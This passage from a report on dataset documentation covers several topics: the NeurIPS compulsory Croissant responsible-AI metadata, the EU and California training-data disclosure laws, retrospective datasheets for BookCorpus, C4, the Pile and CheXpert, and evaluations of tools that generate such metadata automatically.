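The first five items are fields from the 2024 extension. The last two use the provenance vocabulary that Croissant 1.1 recommends. The final item combines much of the information that the extension had put in separate fields, such as the collection period, the instructions to annotators and the platform where they worked, so the eight items cover considerably more than eight of the extension's 20 fields.

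NeurIPS also made the old use-cases field more demanding. Authors could previously fill it in by naming a few tasks. In its online editor, NeurIPS now asks for evidence that the dataset suits those tasks, such as expert validation or a comparison with human performance, and for a list of plausible uses that nobody has tested.

Authors upload the Croissant file from their hosting platform to the editor, fill in the missing items and export the completed file. The instructions tell them to say so explicitly if a dataset contains no personal or sensitive information. For new datasets, this removes the uncertainty over whether an empty field means "none" or "nobody checked". The instructions also warn that licence restrictions carry over from a source dataset to anything built from it.

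NeurIPS says a separate validator checks that the file is valid JSON, follows the Croissant schema and contains all the required RAI fields, and that software can load records from the dataset within a reasonable time.

The penalty for leaving out the RAI fields is not entirely clear. Vanschoren and colleagues wrote that missing metadata "will be flagged during review", while NeurIPS warns in its hosting guidelines that missing metadata "may constitute grounds for rejection". The two statements are compatible if reviewers report an omission and the chairs then decide what to do about it. Authors can't tell from either statement how likely rejection is.

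The guidelines also let authors fill a field with a reference to a section of their paper if Croissant cannot express the information, for example because it includes equations. If authors do this often, many fields may contain little more than "see Appendix C". A person can follow that reference, but a program searching the bias field will find nothing useful.

Complying should be fairly easy for authors who already discuss these subjects in their papers. Most of the papers that volunteers checked for *CroissantMiner* covered intended uses, limitations, biases and social impact, but fewer than a third covered personal or sensitive content. The rule is therefore likely to produce the most new information about personal or sensitive content, though much of it may be statements that a dataset contains none.

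The 2026 rules cover older datasets slightly more than the 2025 rules did. An author who submits a processed version of an existing dataset must host that version, describe the processing and link to the source. For instance, someone who built a new benchmark from Labeled Faces in the Wild would have to name that dataset as the source, but nobody would have to write a Croissant file for the original.

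NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results of the 2026 round by early December 2026.

### What the comparison cannot show

The NeurIPS comparison has no control group. Between 2024 and 2026, the platforms improved their Croissant tools, the format spread, and language models became much better at filling in forms, so authors might have supplied more metadata in 2026 even if it had remained optional. Researchers could estimate how much more by looking at dataset papers from the same years at conferences that did not change their rules.

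The "before" figure is also missing, because the 2025 results do not include the number of authors who submitted a Croissant file in 2024. In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets and widened its scope to the study of evaluation itself. Authors whose contribution is a program or test environment do not need to host a dataset, so the dataset papers in the 2026 "after" group may differ from earlier ones in ways that affect their documentation.

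Some authors may have avoided the rules by submitting elsewhere, but submissions still grew by almost 10% in 2025, so there is no sign of a mass departure. Growth was much slower than before 2024, when submissions roughly doubled every year. This slowdown isn't good evidence that compulsory metadata put people off, because the doubling could not have lasted and the track also adopted the main conference's submission requirements in 2025.

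A bigger limitation is that the validator checks whether a field has a value, not whether the value is true. An author could write that a dataset has no known biases, and the file would pass. Reviewers are the only other safeguard, and the guidelines tell authors that reviewers will check for the information's "presence". Even if a 2026 report showed that every file was complete, it would not show how many of the statements were accurate. To find out, NeurIPS would need people to compare a random sample of the files with the datasets and ask the authors about matters the data don't show, such as annotators' pay.

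### Do compulsory fields produce boilerplate?

Critics of compulsory disclosure expect it to produce boilerplate that would fit almost any dataset. An author rushing to meet a deadline may write that the data "may reflect the biases of its sources", or have a language model write a page to the same effect. If most authors did this, more fields would be filled in but readers would learn nothing from them. Readers might even be worse off, because an empty field at least shows that information is missing. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, cite an analysis of 18 disclosure policies from various fields that found many ineffective or even counterproductive, partly because those who had to disclose found loopholes.

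The objection is strong for the items on bias and social impact, where an author can easily write something too vague to be false. It is weaker for the item on synthetic data, which takes a yes or no answer, and the item on source datasets, which requires links. An author can still lie about these but can't answer with generalities.

In 2025 the same track left the RAI fields optional, and hardly anyone used them. Now that the fields are compulsory, some authors who would have left one empty will fill it with boilerplate, which is little worse. Others already have a good paragraph on limitations in their paper and will copy it into the file. The rule is worthwhile if enough authors do this, which seems plausible because many papers already discuss limitations.

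Once the 2026 datasets are public, researchers could measure boilerplate in their bias fields with fairly little work. A program could compare the fields across all the files and flag near-identical wording, and people could then count how many of the rest name a specific group, place or quantity. Until someone does this, the best available evidence comes from companies subject to disclosure laws.

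### The European template for training summaries

The European and Californian laws require summaries about models, so a company can comply with both without writing any Croissant metadata. People who publish a dataset but no model have no duties under these provisions. The laws are still relevant because they compel disclosure about data and also cover models released before they took effect, whereas no conference has tried to apply its rules retroactively to datasets.

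Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. This includes providers of models released under open-source licences. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form providers must use. The form has three sections (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

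The first section identifies the provider and the model, and gives the types of training data and their approximate amounts. The second lists the sources. Providers must name the large public datasets they used, describe private ones, and state whether they trained on their users' data or on synthetic data. For data scraped from the web, they must name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and give the collection period and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The third section covers copyright and the removal of illegal content.

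This overlaps with the Croissant fields on sources, collection and synthetic data. But the template exists mainly to help people such as copyright holders exercise their legal rights, so a provider can complete it without giving the detail about annotators or social impact that goes in the RAI fields.

The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. If these providers cannot supply some information "despite best efforts", because it is unavailable or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, they should state and justify the gap in the summary. This goes further than Bender and Friedman's advice for older datasets, because a stated reason would let readers distinguish lost records from those that were too burdensome to retrieve.

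The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the start of enforcement for training summaries, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August.

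### What model providers have published

Few companies complied with the duty in the first few months. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from other providers, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not claim to follow it.

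They assessed these five documents against 242 criteria, such as whether a provider gave a contact address. Each criterion was worth one point, half a point or nothing, with more weight on important information. One person scored each document and another checked the result. Transparency scores reflect how clear, complete, consistent and correct a document was, and usefulness scores reflect how easily readers could find, understand and act on it.

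| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

A provider can score high while disclosing little. Bria AI states that it used only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. The researchers also left out criteria that did not apply. At the other extreme, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data with boilerplate that could appear in a document about any model: "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

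Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the research group behind the study, at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 by 7 August 2026. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80, along with 46 models whose summaries seemed to be missing. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines prompted more summaries than the legal duty alone, although companies also released many new models meanwhile. About two thirds of models had a summary on both dates, so the newer models were no better covered.

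The December list also includes grades for 64 of the summaries. For transparency, 46 received a C or C+, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Six received an A or A+, all from organizations much smaller than the American companies: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. For usefulness, 27 summaries received a D+ or lower.

In August, AI Accountability Lab gave examples of flaws in the weaker ones. Most providers named Common Crawl as a source without specifying which of its dated collections they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. None listed the websites they had crawled themselves, although the template requires domains. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did. The lab concluded that most providers were treating the requirement as a formality.

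Some providers gave nearly empty answers on the compulsory form, which supports the boilerplate objection, but others gave detailed ones, so a mandate does not force everyone down to the level of the least willing. The providers with detailed summaries may have had less to fear, because several of them train on open data and have few trade secrets or lawsuits to worry about. The grades are the lab's judgement, not rulings by the AI Office, which could still demand better answers.

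The template's format adds to the problem because it is a six-page word-processor document with space for prose. Blankvoort and colleagues found that providers filled it in so differently that comparing the answers took much more work. Some published a PDF and others a web page, in places that were hard to find. The researchers recommend more structured questions and a single official site for all the summaries. Machine-readable formats such as Croissant were a response to similar problems with datasheets, so the EU could probably have avoided some of this by starting with a schema.

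Outsiders also have few ways to check the summaries. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so questioning a model does not reliably reveal what its makers trained it on, and reveals even less about whether people consented. A published dataset is easier to check because anyone can download it and compare the contents with the metadata.

Evidence on older models is only beginning to appear. Months ahead of the 2027 deadline, Microsoft has published summaries for several models from before August 2025, including Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023. Companies can evidently write such documents for models that are several years old, at least when the developer still exists. AI Accountability Lab had not yet graded these summaries in early December. Their quality, and the number of gaps Microsoft declares, will give a better idea of how much information about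 older models survives.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data on their websites, and covers systems and substantial updates released since 1 January 2022 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers had to document these older systems from the day the law took effect, whereas the EU gave providers two years.

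The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data and their purpose, the number of data points, the collection dates, and any cleaning or processing. Developers must also disclose whether the data includes personal information, synthetic data or copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed it. They can give the number of data points as a range, or as an estimate for datasets that keep changing. The law exempts certain systems for security, aviation and national defence, but it does not exempt small companies.

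Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. Shen and colleagues found that an early version required "a description" of the datasets, and that legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after industry groups objected that the bill would expose trade secrets. Later amendments replaced exact sizes with ranges and limited the law to generative AI. The final text sets no penalty of its own, but a state assembly committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law in its analysis as the likely means of enforcement.

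On 29 December 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to strike down even the weakened version of the law, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The company argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets without compensation, and the First by compelling it to speak. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". California replies that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

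In early March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. One judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case, so the decision will not settle the constitutional questions.

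The large developers, including xAI itself, have published disclosures, but most of the content is very general. OpenAI's short document lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Shen and colleagues judged Anthropic's document, which gives some information on how the company acquired and processed data, the most detailed of these three, but found none of the three specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

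Because OpenAI describes all its systems together, complying for older ones takes little work: it does not have to reconstruct the training data of any particular system. Its document gives the start of data collection as around 2018, but someone looking for what went into a 2022 model will find the same broad categories that apply to the latest models.

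## Case reports of older datasets documented by hand

NeurIPS does not require anyone to document a dataset already in circulation, but some researchers have done so voluntarily. The best-known cases date from 2021 and 2022. Some of these researchers had little more than a copy of the files, while others had made the dataset themselves or worked with people who had.

### BookCorpus: outsiders with a copy of the files

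BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books, mostly novels, that researchers from the University of Toronto and MIT gathered from the e-book site Smashwords. They introduced it in 2015 in a project on matching films to books, and described it in only a few sentences and six summary statistics. Google later used it to train BERT, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) worked through all the datasheet questions for BookCorpus. "Documentation debt", a term they took from an earlier paper, is the backlog that builds up when many people use a dataset that nobody has properly described.

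Bandy and Vincent first had to get the data, because the makers no longer distributed BookCorpus and their web page advised visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords. They found the original files still on the server through a security vulnerability, which they reported to the makers. For comparison, they downloaded BookCorpusOpen, a replica from 2020, and collected the listings (without the text) of 411,826 books on Smashwords in April 2021.

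BookCorpus came as folders for 16 genres, with one file per book, and as two large files with one sentence per line. The sentence files matched the published totals exactly, at 74,004,228 sentences and 984,846,357 words, so they were very probably the original data. The book files had over 170 million fewer words. Of the book files, 98 were empty and 655 were shorter than the makers' stated minimum of 20,000 words. Bandy and Vincent could not fully explain the difference in word counts.

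BookCorpus's makers had reported 11,038 books. By comparing file names and then the files themselves, Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 unique books. Of these, 4,255 appeared once, 2,101 twice, and the other 829 three to five times. Many of the duplicates probably arose because Smashwords lists a book under several genres and each genre folder has its own copy.

BookCorpus never had a stated licence, but many of the books had their own restrictions. A notice asking readers who had not bought the book to go back to Smashwords and buy a copy appeared 788 times. Another, which appeared 111 times, said that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes". Bandy and Vincent concluded that distributing BookCorpus had violated the restrictions on many books, and left the legal details to copyright experts. They also matched 2,680 of the books to current listings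 and found that 406 were no longer free and would have cost $1,182.21 in total.

The genres were skewed too, especially towards romance.

| Genre | BookCorpus | BookCorpusOpen | Smashwords in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 26.1% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Fantasy | 13.6% | 17.2% | 10.6% |
| Science fiction | 7.5% | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| New adult | 6.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Vampires | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Adventure | 3.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% |

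These figures understate the skew toward romance. The BookCorpus column gives shares of all 11,038 files, including duplicates, while the Smashwords column counts each book once. A folder can't contain two files with the same name, so the 2,880 files in the romance folder are all different books, or 40% of the 7,185 unique books. However, the Smashwords listings are several years newer than BookCorpus, and the site seems to have changed its genres, since nothing is listed under "Vampires". Bandy and Vincent were concerned about the romance novels because many contain explicit scenes and gender stereotypes, which a language model could reproduce in other contexts.

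The datasheet lists "Unknown" for who collected the books, what they were paid, when they did it and whether they kept the raw files. It lists "Likely no" for whether there was an ethical review and whether the writers were notified. Several of these answers are based on the original paper not mentioning the subject, so the dataset's creators might still be able to settle them. Bandy and Vincent also couldn't confirm that Google had used this version of the files for BERT.

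In their retrospective datasheet for BookCorpus, Bandy and Vincent could only estimate the number of writers, because the dataset has no list of authors. They applied the 2021 ratio of writers to free books on Smashwords and got about 3,490. But they entered 7,815 books instead of 7,185, and the correct result is about 3,208. Readers can spot the error because the datasheet includes the calculation, which is a good reason for people who document old datasets to show their working.

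By a rough count, this datasheet has enough information to fill ten of Croissant's 20 RAI fields and partly fill two more, on the collection period and preprocessing. Most of the other eight concern labelling, which hardly applies to BookCorpus. Two outsiders recovered much of the relevant information for a dataset with almost no documentation, though they needed a security flaw to get the files.

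### C4: rebuilding a dataset from its recipe

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made to train language models. They published the code to create it, but running it cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, released a downloadable copy containing 365 million documents from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot of the web. They also released two versions with fewer filters, which let them study both what C4's makers had removed and what remained.

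Google's patent site supplied more of C4's text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so some of the text is probably machine translation. C4 also contains material from tests that researchers use to evaluate language models. The share of test items that appeared word for word ranged from under 2% to more than half, depending on the test. A model trained on C4 may therefore do well on some tests partly because the items were in its training data.

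C4's makers filtered out every page containing a word from a public list of obscene and sexual terms. Bandy and Vincent used the same list to look for offensive sentences in BookCorpus, but warned that a listed word does not make a sentence offensive. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 pages removed from C4 by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. They also used software to estimate each document's dialect and found that the filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

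An outsider could put these figures directly into the RAI field on biases, but they describe the software's estimate of a text's dialect, not its author's identity. Dodge and colleagues considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to determine who wrote the pages.

They also had to estimate when and where people had written the pages. For dates, they used the first time the Internet Archive saved a page, available for about 65% of addresses. By this measure, 92% of the pages they sampled dated from 2011 to 2019, but the archive sometimes saves a page many months after its creation. For countries, they used the location of the server, and 51.3% of pages were on servers in the United States. Many websites store their pages abroad, so a server's location is weak evidence of where a particular author lived. If someone copies such estimates into a metadata field without explaining the method,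 readers will mistake them for facts.

At least one later team used this documentation. *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes a language model for finance, cites Dodge and colleagues on the large share of patents in C4. About a fifth of the model's training data still came from C4, so there is no sign that the finding changed the team's decision to use it.

### The Pile and CheXpert: documentation with the makers' help

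The Pile is an 825-gigabyte text collection that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources. About a year after its release, its makers documented it themselves in *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) and could answer questions that outsiders would have had to leave open. They state that no formal ethical review took place because EleutherAI had no review board, and that people who collected new data were invited to co-author the paper as compensation.

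"Datasheet for the Pile" contains much less information about the material taken from others than about the datasets made for the Pile. The Pile's creators did not know how the Free Law Project had collected its court opinions, how OpenSubtitles had obtained its film subtitles, or what anyone had been paid for this work. For Books3, a set of almost 200,000 books copied from a private file-sharing site, the datasheet refers readers to the person who created it or the site that hosted it. It also warns that it can't replace datasheets for the original collections. When a dataset consists largely of other datasets, even its makers can therefore document only part of it.

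The makers' answers also contain mistakes. Two passages still have a placeholder where the date should be. According to the datasheet, all data collection ended before 1 September 2020, but the data includes posts from the forum Hacker News up to about 20 September. The makers answered "Not applicable" when asked whether anyone could identify individuals from the data, although the Pile contains emails between employees of the energy company Enron. A program could catch the placeholders, but only someone who knows the data would notice the last error.

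CheXpert, a set of about 224,000 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, had better documentation to begin with. Two researchers at Florida Atlantic University and three of the dataset's original makers wrote a datasheet for it, using the published paper, the website and the code that extracted the labels (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021, *Structured dataset documentation*). They calculated that about 15% of patients account for half of the images and that the training set includes only three infants. They also recorded that the hospital's review board had approved the project, and that federal and hospital rules waived individual consent because the data was de-identified.

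They could not say which X-ray machine had produced each image, which matters because the type of machine can affect how well a model works. The datasheet lists this information as not available and states that the raw images and reports would remain private. Three years later, *CheXpert Plus* (2024) released the radiologists' reports along with 47 items of technical metadata for each image. The hospital had kept much information that was missing from the public files, so "not available" in a datasheet may mean only that the information was not public at the time.

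Garbin and colleagues also answered "No" to the question on sensitive data, even though the question gives health data as an example and CheXpert consists of patients' X-rays labeled for medical conditions. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey that briefly describes many datasets, lists the patients' sex and age as sensitive features. The survey uses "sensitive" for characteristics that matter when testing a model for fairness, so its authors may have had a different question in mind. Either way, a program that filters datasets by this field would treat CheXpert differently depending on which description it read.

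### Recent cases in medicine

Muthu and Shalen retrofitted part of LIDC-IDRI, a collection of chest scans, to demonstrate the standard they proposed in 2026. They chose the 100 patients whose scans had the thinnest slices, converted the files and built new metadata from the originals. They could calculate how closely the radiologists' outlines overlapped (0.78 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1), but they couldn't recover who had drawn each outline because the original project had removed the names. They entered "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel" as the annotator rather than invent identities. The result passed all 21 of the standard's automatic checks, which shows that a file can pass even when a field lacks the information it was meant to hold.

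The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) is creating documentation on a larger scale and says its online library, ATLAS, held more than 230 cards for models and datasets in 2026. The society offers software that can fill in a draft from existing documents, checks submissions against a schema, tests their links and gives each published card a permanent identifier (a DOI).

These checks do not ensure that a card describes the right thing. RSNA's *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset sample* (2025) draws on a 2023 study in which another group used CheXpert to examine bias. The card's ethical review field lists that study's exemption, which it received because it used public data, but the original project went through a review at Stanford. Someone who took the card for a description of CheXpert as a whole would wrongly conclude that the original project was exempt.

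The Bridge2AI programme shows that documentation can be hard even for new data. One of its four data projects, a study of type 2 diabetes, has 13 types of measurements from more than 1,000 people. Its researchers wrote a Healthsheet, a version of the datasheet for health data. Caufield, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Standards in the Preparation of Biomedical Research Metadata*, report that this "proved to be a laborious task", although they expect later Healthsheets to go faster. The researchers were documenting their own recent work, so lost records and absent colleagues can't fully explain the effort. Two other Bridge2AI projects are working on generating Croissant files from metadata they already have.

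### What can be recovered

The cases suggest three classes of information.

| Class | Examples from the cases | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable again from the data | Duplicate books, copyright notices, images per patient, overlap between annotators | Access to the right version of the files |
| Preserved in papers, code, emails or private records | Selection rules, ethical approval, funding, the hospital's technical metadata | Surviving records and somebody willing to share them |
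| Lost | Dates nobody wrote down, identities nobody kept, reasons for choices that everyone has forgotten | Nothing can bring it back |

Public access to information about a dataset can change. CheXpert's technical metadata moved from private records to public files. But if BookCorpus's makers have fixed the vulnerability that Bandy and Vincent reported, later investigators may be unable to repeat the counts on the original files.

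If a project removed its annotators' names but kept a private list, someone could still document the annotators' qualifications without naming them. If the project destroyed the list, only a general description of the group remains, as with LIDC-IDRI.

Investigators can sometimes establish that nobody asked for consent, as with BookCorpus. Better metadata can't fix this. The books' writers could give permission now, but that wouldn't change what happened in 2014. If a dataset's makers did ask but lost the forms, outsiders usually can't tell whether they ever asked.

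Web pages can change or disappear after they are copied into a dataset, which makes the dataset harder to document later. Bandy and Vincent matched only 37% of the books in BookCorpus to listings on Smashwords, and they had no price or other details for the rest. C4 was easier to document because Common Crawl keeps dated snapshots, so researchers could go back to the pages C4 was built from. A dataset scraped directly from live websites has no such backup unless its makers kept one.

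Some knowledge about a dataset exists only in the memories of the people who made it. The BookCorpus paper has seven authors but does not specify who collected the books, so anyone who wants to ask has to guess whom to contact. Bender and Friedman could document the annotators of the hate-speech tweets because the dataset's creator was available to help.

BookCorpus's creators stopped distributing it, but others have made replicas. The 2020 replica goes by several names, including BookCorpusOpen, BookCorpus2 and Books1. It has 17,868 books, so the counts from the original don't apply to it. Nobody is responsible for keeping the descriptions of these versions consistent, and a paper that mentions only "BookCorpus" may refer to any of them.

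### Who can describe someone else's dataset

Outsiders can count duplicates in a public dataset without its makers' approval, and the makers should not be able to veto unwelcome findings. BookCorpus's makers, for example, had little reason to draw attention to its copyright problems. But some metadata records permissions or promises, such as a licence or a maintenance plan, and outsiders can only report whether these exist. They can also list uses that the dataset seems suited to, but should not present these as the makers' intentions.

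When documentation written by outsiders looks official, readers may attribute its statements to the dataset's makers, who never made them. TIB, a German national library for science and technology, has had a catalogue record for CheXpert since December 2024, with a new DOI. The suggested citation is to Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2024), *CheXpert*, as if the makers had published the dataset that year. The record links to an article from 2022 instead of the 2019 paper that introduced the data, and does not name the record's writer. The RSNA card lists three of CheXpert's makers as authors but does not identify who wrote the card.

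The BookCorpus datasheet avoids this problem. Bandy and Vincent put their own names on it, call it "retrospective" in the title, mark the questions they added with a plus sign, and distinguish "No" from "Likely no" and "Unknown" in their answers.

A Croissant file could do something similar. Schema.org, on which Croissant builds, has separate properties for the creator of a dataset and the publisher of the structured description. If Bandy and Vincent turned their datasheet into metadata, part of it might look like this:

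```json
"creator": { "@type": "Person", "name": "Yukun Zhu" },
"sdPublisher": { "@type": "Person", "name": "Jack Bandy" },
"sdDatePublished": "2021-05",
"rai:dataCollectionMissingData":
  "Counted in the files: 98 are empty. Cause unknown.",
"rai:dataCollectionTimeframe":
  "Not available. Before December 2015, from the paper's date."
```

This shortened example names one person in each role. The last field would fail a strict check because it should contain dates under the RAI specification, which has no standard way to express "some time before". The author could put the explanation in the general field on data collection instead. File checksums would also show which version the description covers.

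Makers and outsiders will sometimes disagree, as they do in describing CheXpert's sensitive data. A hosting platform could display both statements with their authors and dates instead of letting one overwrite the other. Makers should be able to reply, since they may be able to correct a fact or fill in an "Unknown". If they don't reply, readers can still judge the outsider's evidence.

### Limits of the case reports

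All the older datasets in these cases are well known, and investigators often chose them for that reason. They have published papers, many users and, in some cases, several copies. Most datasets on Hugging Face had no description when Yang and colleagues counted them, so someone documenting a typical one would have much less to work with. Researchers are also more likely to publish a finished datasheet than an account of giving up, so these cases probably make documenting older datasets look more successful than it is.

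It is also hard to tell from these case reports how much work the documentation took. Investigators rarely record their hours, so a task described as "laborious" could have taken two days or two months. The studies of BookCorpus and C4 were research projects that went well beyond filling in a form, and someone completing only the RAI fields could have skipped some of the analysis. No one had a second team document the same dataset independently, so it is unclear how many of the answers another careful investigator would have reached.

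## Tests of automatic tools for retrofitting

Bandy and Vincent needed a full research project to document BookCorpus, and the platforms host hundreds of thousands of datasets, so most older datasets will get standard metadata only if software produces much of it. A program can recover a dataset's structure from its files, but recovering the context requires a language model to read papers and web pages. In tests published in 2026, tools recovered structure much better than context.

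### Recovering structure from files

In May 2026, researchers at MIT and other institutions released Croissant Baker, an open-source command-line program that generates structural metadata. It runs on the user's own computer without an internet connection, so restricted data can stay where it is. Platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate structural metadata only after somebody uploads the data, which hospitals and companies often can't do because of privacy rules, contracts or trade secrets.

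The program works in four stages:

1. It searches the dataset's folder for files and calculates each file's size and checksum.
2. It passes each file to a handler, a module that can read one format. The file extension isn't always enough to choose one. A ".json" file may contain ordinary records or patient records in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, so the program also checks the contents.
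3. The handler extracts the structure, such as column names, data types and the number of rows.
4. The program assembles the results into a Croissant file and validates it with the `mlcroissant` library.

The third stage varies by format. For Parquet files, the handler only has to copy each column's type. For CSV files, it infers from a sample of rows whether a column holds whole numbers, decimals, dates or text. For medical scans, it reads only the header, so it doesn't have to load the image. Heart recordings in the WFDB format span several files, including a header with the sampling rate and the names of the electrodes' signals. In one collection, the program correctly grouped 213 such files into 71 recordings.

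None of this uses a language model. The same files always produce the same structural metadata, and a reviewer can trace every value to the files or to something the user typed.

The developers tested the program on several collections that they had not used while building it.

| Collection | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025 papers | Croissant files submitted with the papers | 97.9% of types agreed, across 235 fields |
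| 55 Open Targets datasets on genes and drugs | Metadata written by the producers | 97.4% of types agreed, across 819 fields |
| Artificial patient records in FHIR | Official definitions of the format | 97.8% of types agreed, across 406 fields |
| 51 brain-research datasets from OpenNeuro | No reference metadata | All 51 Croissant files were valid |

The program produced no metadata for one of the 25 NeurIPS datasets. It doesn't support that dataset's format, so it stopped with an error message.

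The NeurIPS figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only fields that appeared in both files, so it would not reveal columns that the program had missed. All 25 datasets were also on Hugging Face, which generates Croissant files automatically, so in most cases the test probably compared two programs' output for the same data. The Open Targets test is more convincing because the producers wrote that metadata themselves. Croissant Baker recovered every column name, and all 21 type mismatches were in columns of whole numbers that the producers had labelled as decimals, where the program's label was arguably better. However, Open Targets uses Parquet, which is one of the easiest formats to read.

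In the patient records, the program labelled a column that should hold decimals as whole numbers, because all its values in a sample of ten patients happened to be whole. A person would need to know the format's definition to notice the error.

The program is fast enough for large collections. On a laptop, the developers tested it on two versions of MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records available only under an agreement. It processed a 9.92-gigabyte version with 31 compressed tables in 13.3 seconds. A 3.67-gigabyte version took longer, 32.2 seconds, probably because it was split into 366 files.

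The developers also uploaded seven open datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle and compared the resulting metadata with Croissant Baker's. For a sample of intensive-care records, Hugging Face described no columns. Kaggle labelled four columns of minutes since admission as dates, whereas Croissant Baker labelled them as whole numbers. Kaggle did better on another dataset, where it recognised web addresses that Croissant Baker missed. The developers chose the datasets, and most came from medicine, the field Croissant Baker was mainly designed for, so it may have less of an advantage elsewhere.

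The program doesn't detect links between tables, such as a patient number that appears in several of them. Users have to type in the description, licence, creators and any RAI fields themselves.

These methods depend on a dataset's format, not its age. Croissant Baker can describe the photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, but it has no handler for plain text, so it would probably skip the lists of pairs needed for the test. It also wouldn't detect that the file names contain the names of the people pictured. Someone would have to add both by hand or write a handler.

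### How CroissantMiner tests the recovery of context

Arda and colleagues published *CroissantMiner* in October 2026 to measure how well language models can fill in Croissant's fields from a paper. Much of the evidence about what details dataset papers contain also comes from its 602 papers.

The answer key covers the 102 papers for which volunteers checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's drafts. The volunteers rated each of the 3,060 values and blanks as correct, partly correct or not correct, and labelled the type of error, giving 9,595 ratings in total. A majority vote settled 95% of cases, and two of the researchers decided the rest. In a later audit, the researchers revised 191 values.

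They used 14 of these papers for development and tested 24 systems on the other 88. They scored short and long fields differently:

- For seven of the ten core fields, such as the licence and publication date, an answer had to match the key exactly after minor differences in format were removed.
- For the other three core fields (description, creators and preferred citation), the score depended on how many words the answer shared with the key.
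- For the 20 RAI fields, another language model, GLM-5, compared the meaning with the key and gave one point, half a point or nothing.

A system scored zero for a field if it left out information that was in the key or filled in a field that was blank in the key. Fields that were blank in both the key and the system's output did not count. The composite score is the average over all 30 fields, so two thirds of it comes from the RAI fields.

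| Method | Model | Core fields | RAI fields | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.709 |
| Single pass | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.699 |
| Single pass | GPT-5.4 | 0.653 | 0.671 | 0.665 |
| Single pass | Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.698 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Single pass | Llama 4 Scout | 0.506 | 0.334 | 0.391 |
| Tool-using agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.734 | 0.610 | 0.652 |
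| Parallel specialists | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.699 | 0.621 | 0.647 |
| Triage and critique | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.675 | 0.599 | 0.624 |
| Locate, then extract | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | 0.528 | 0.566 |

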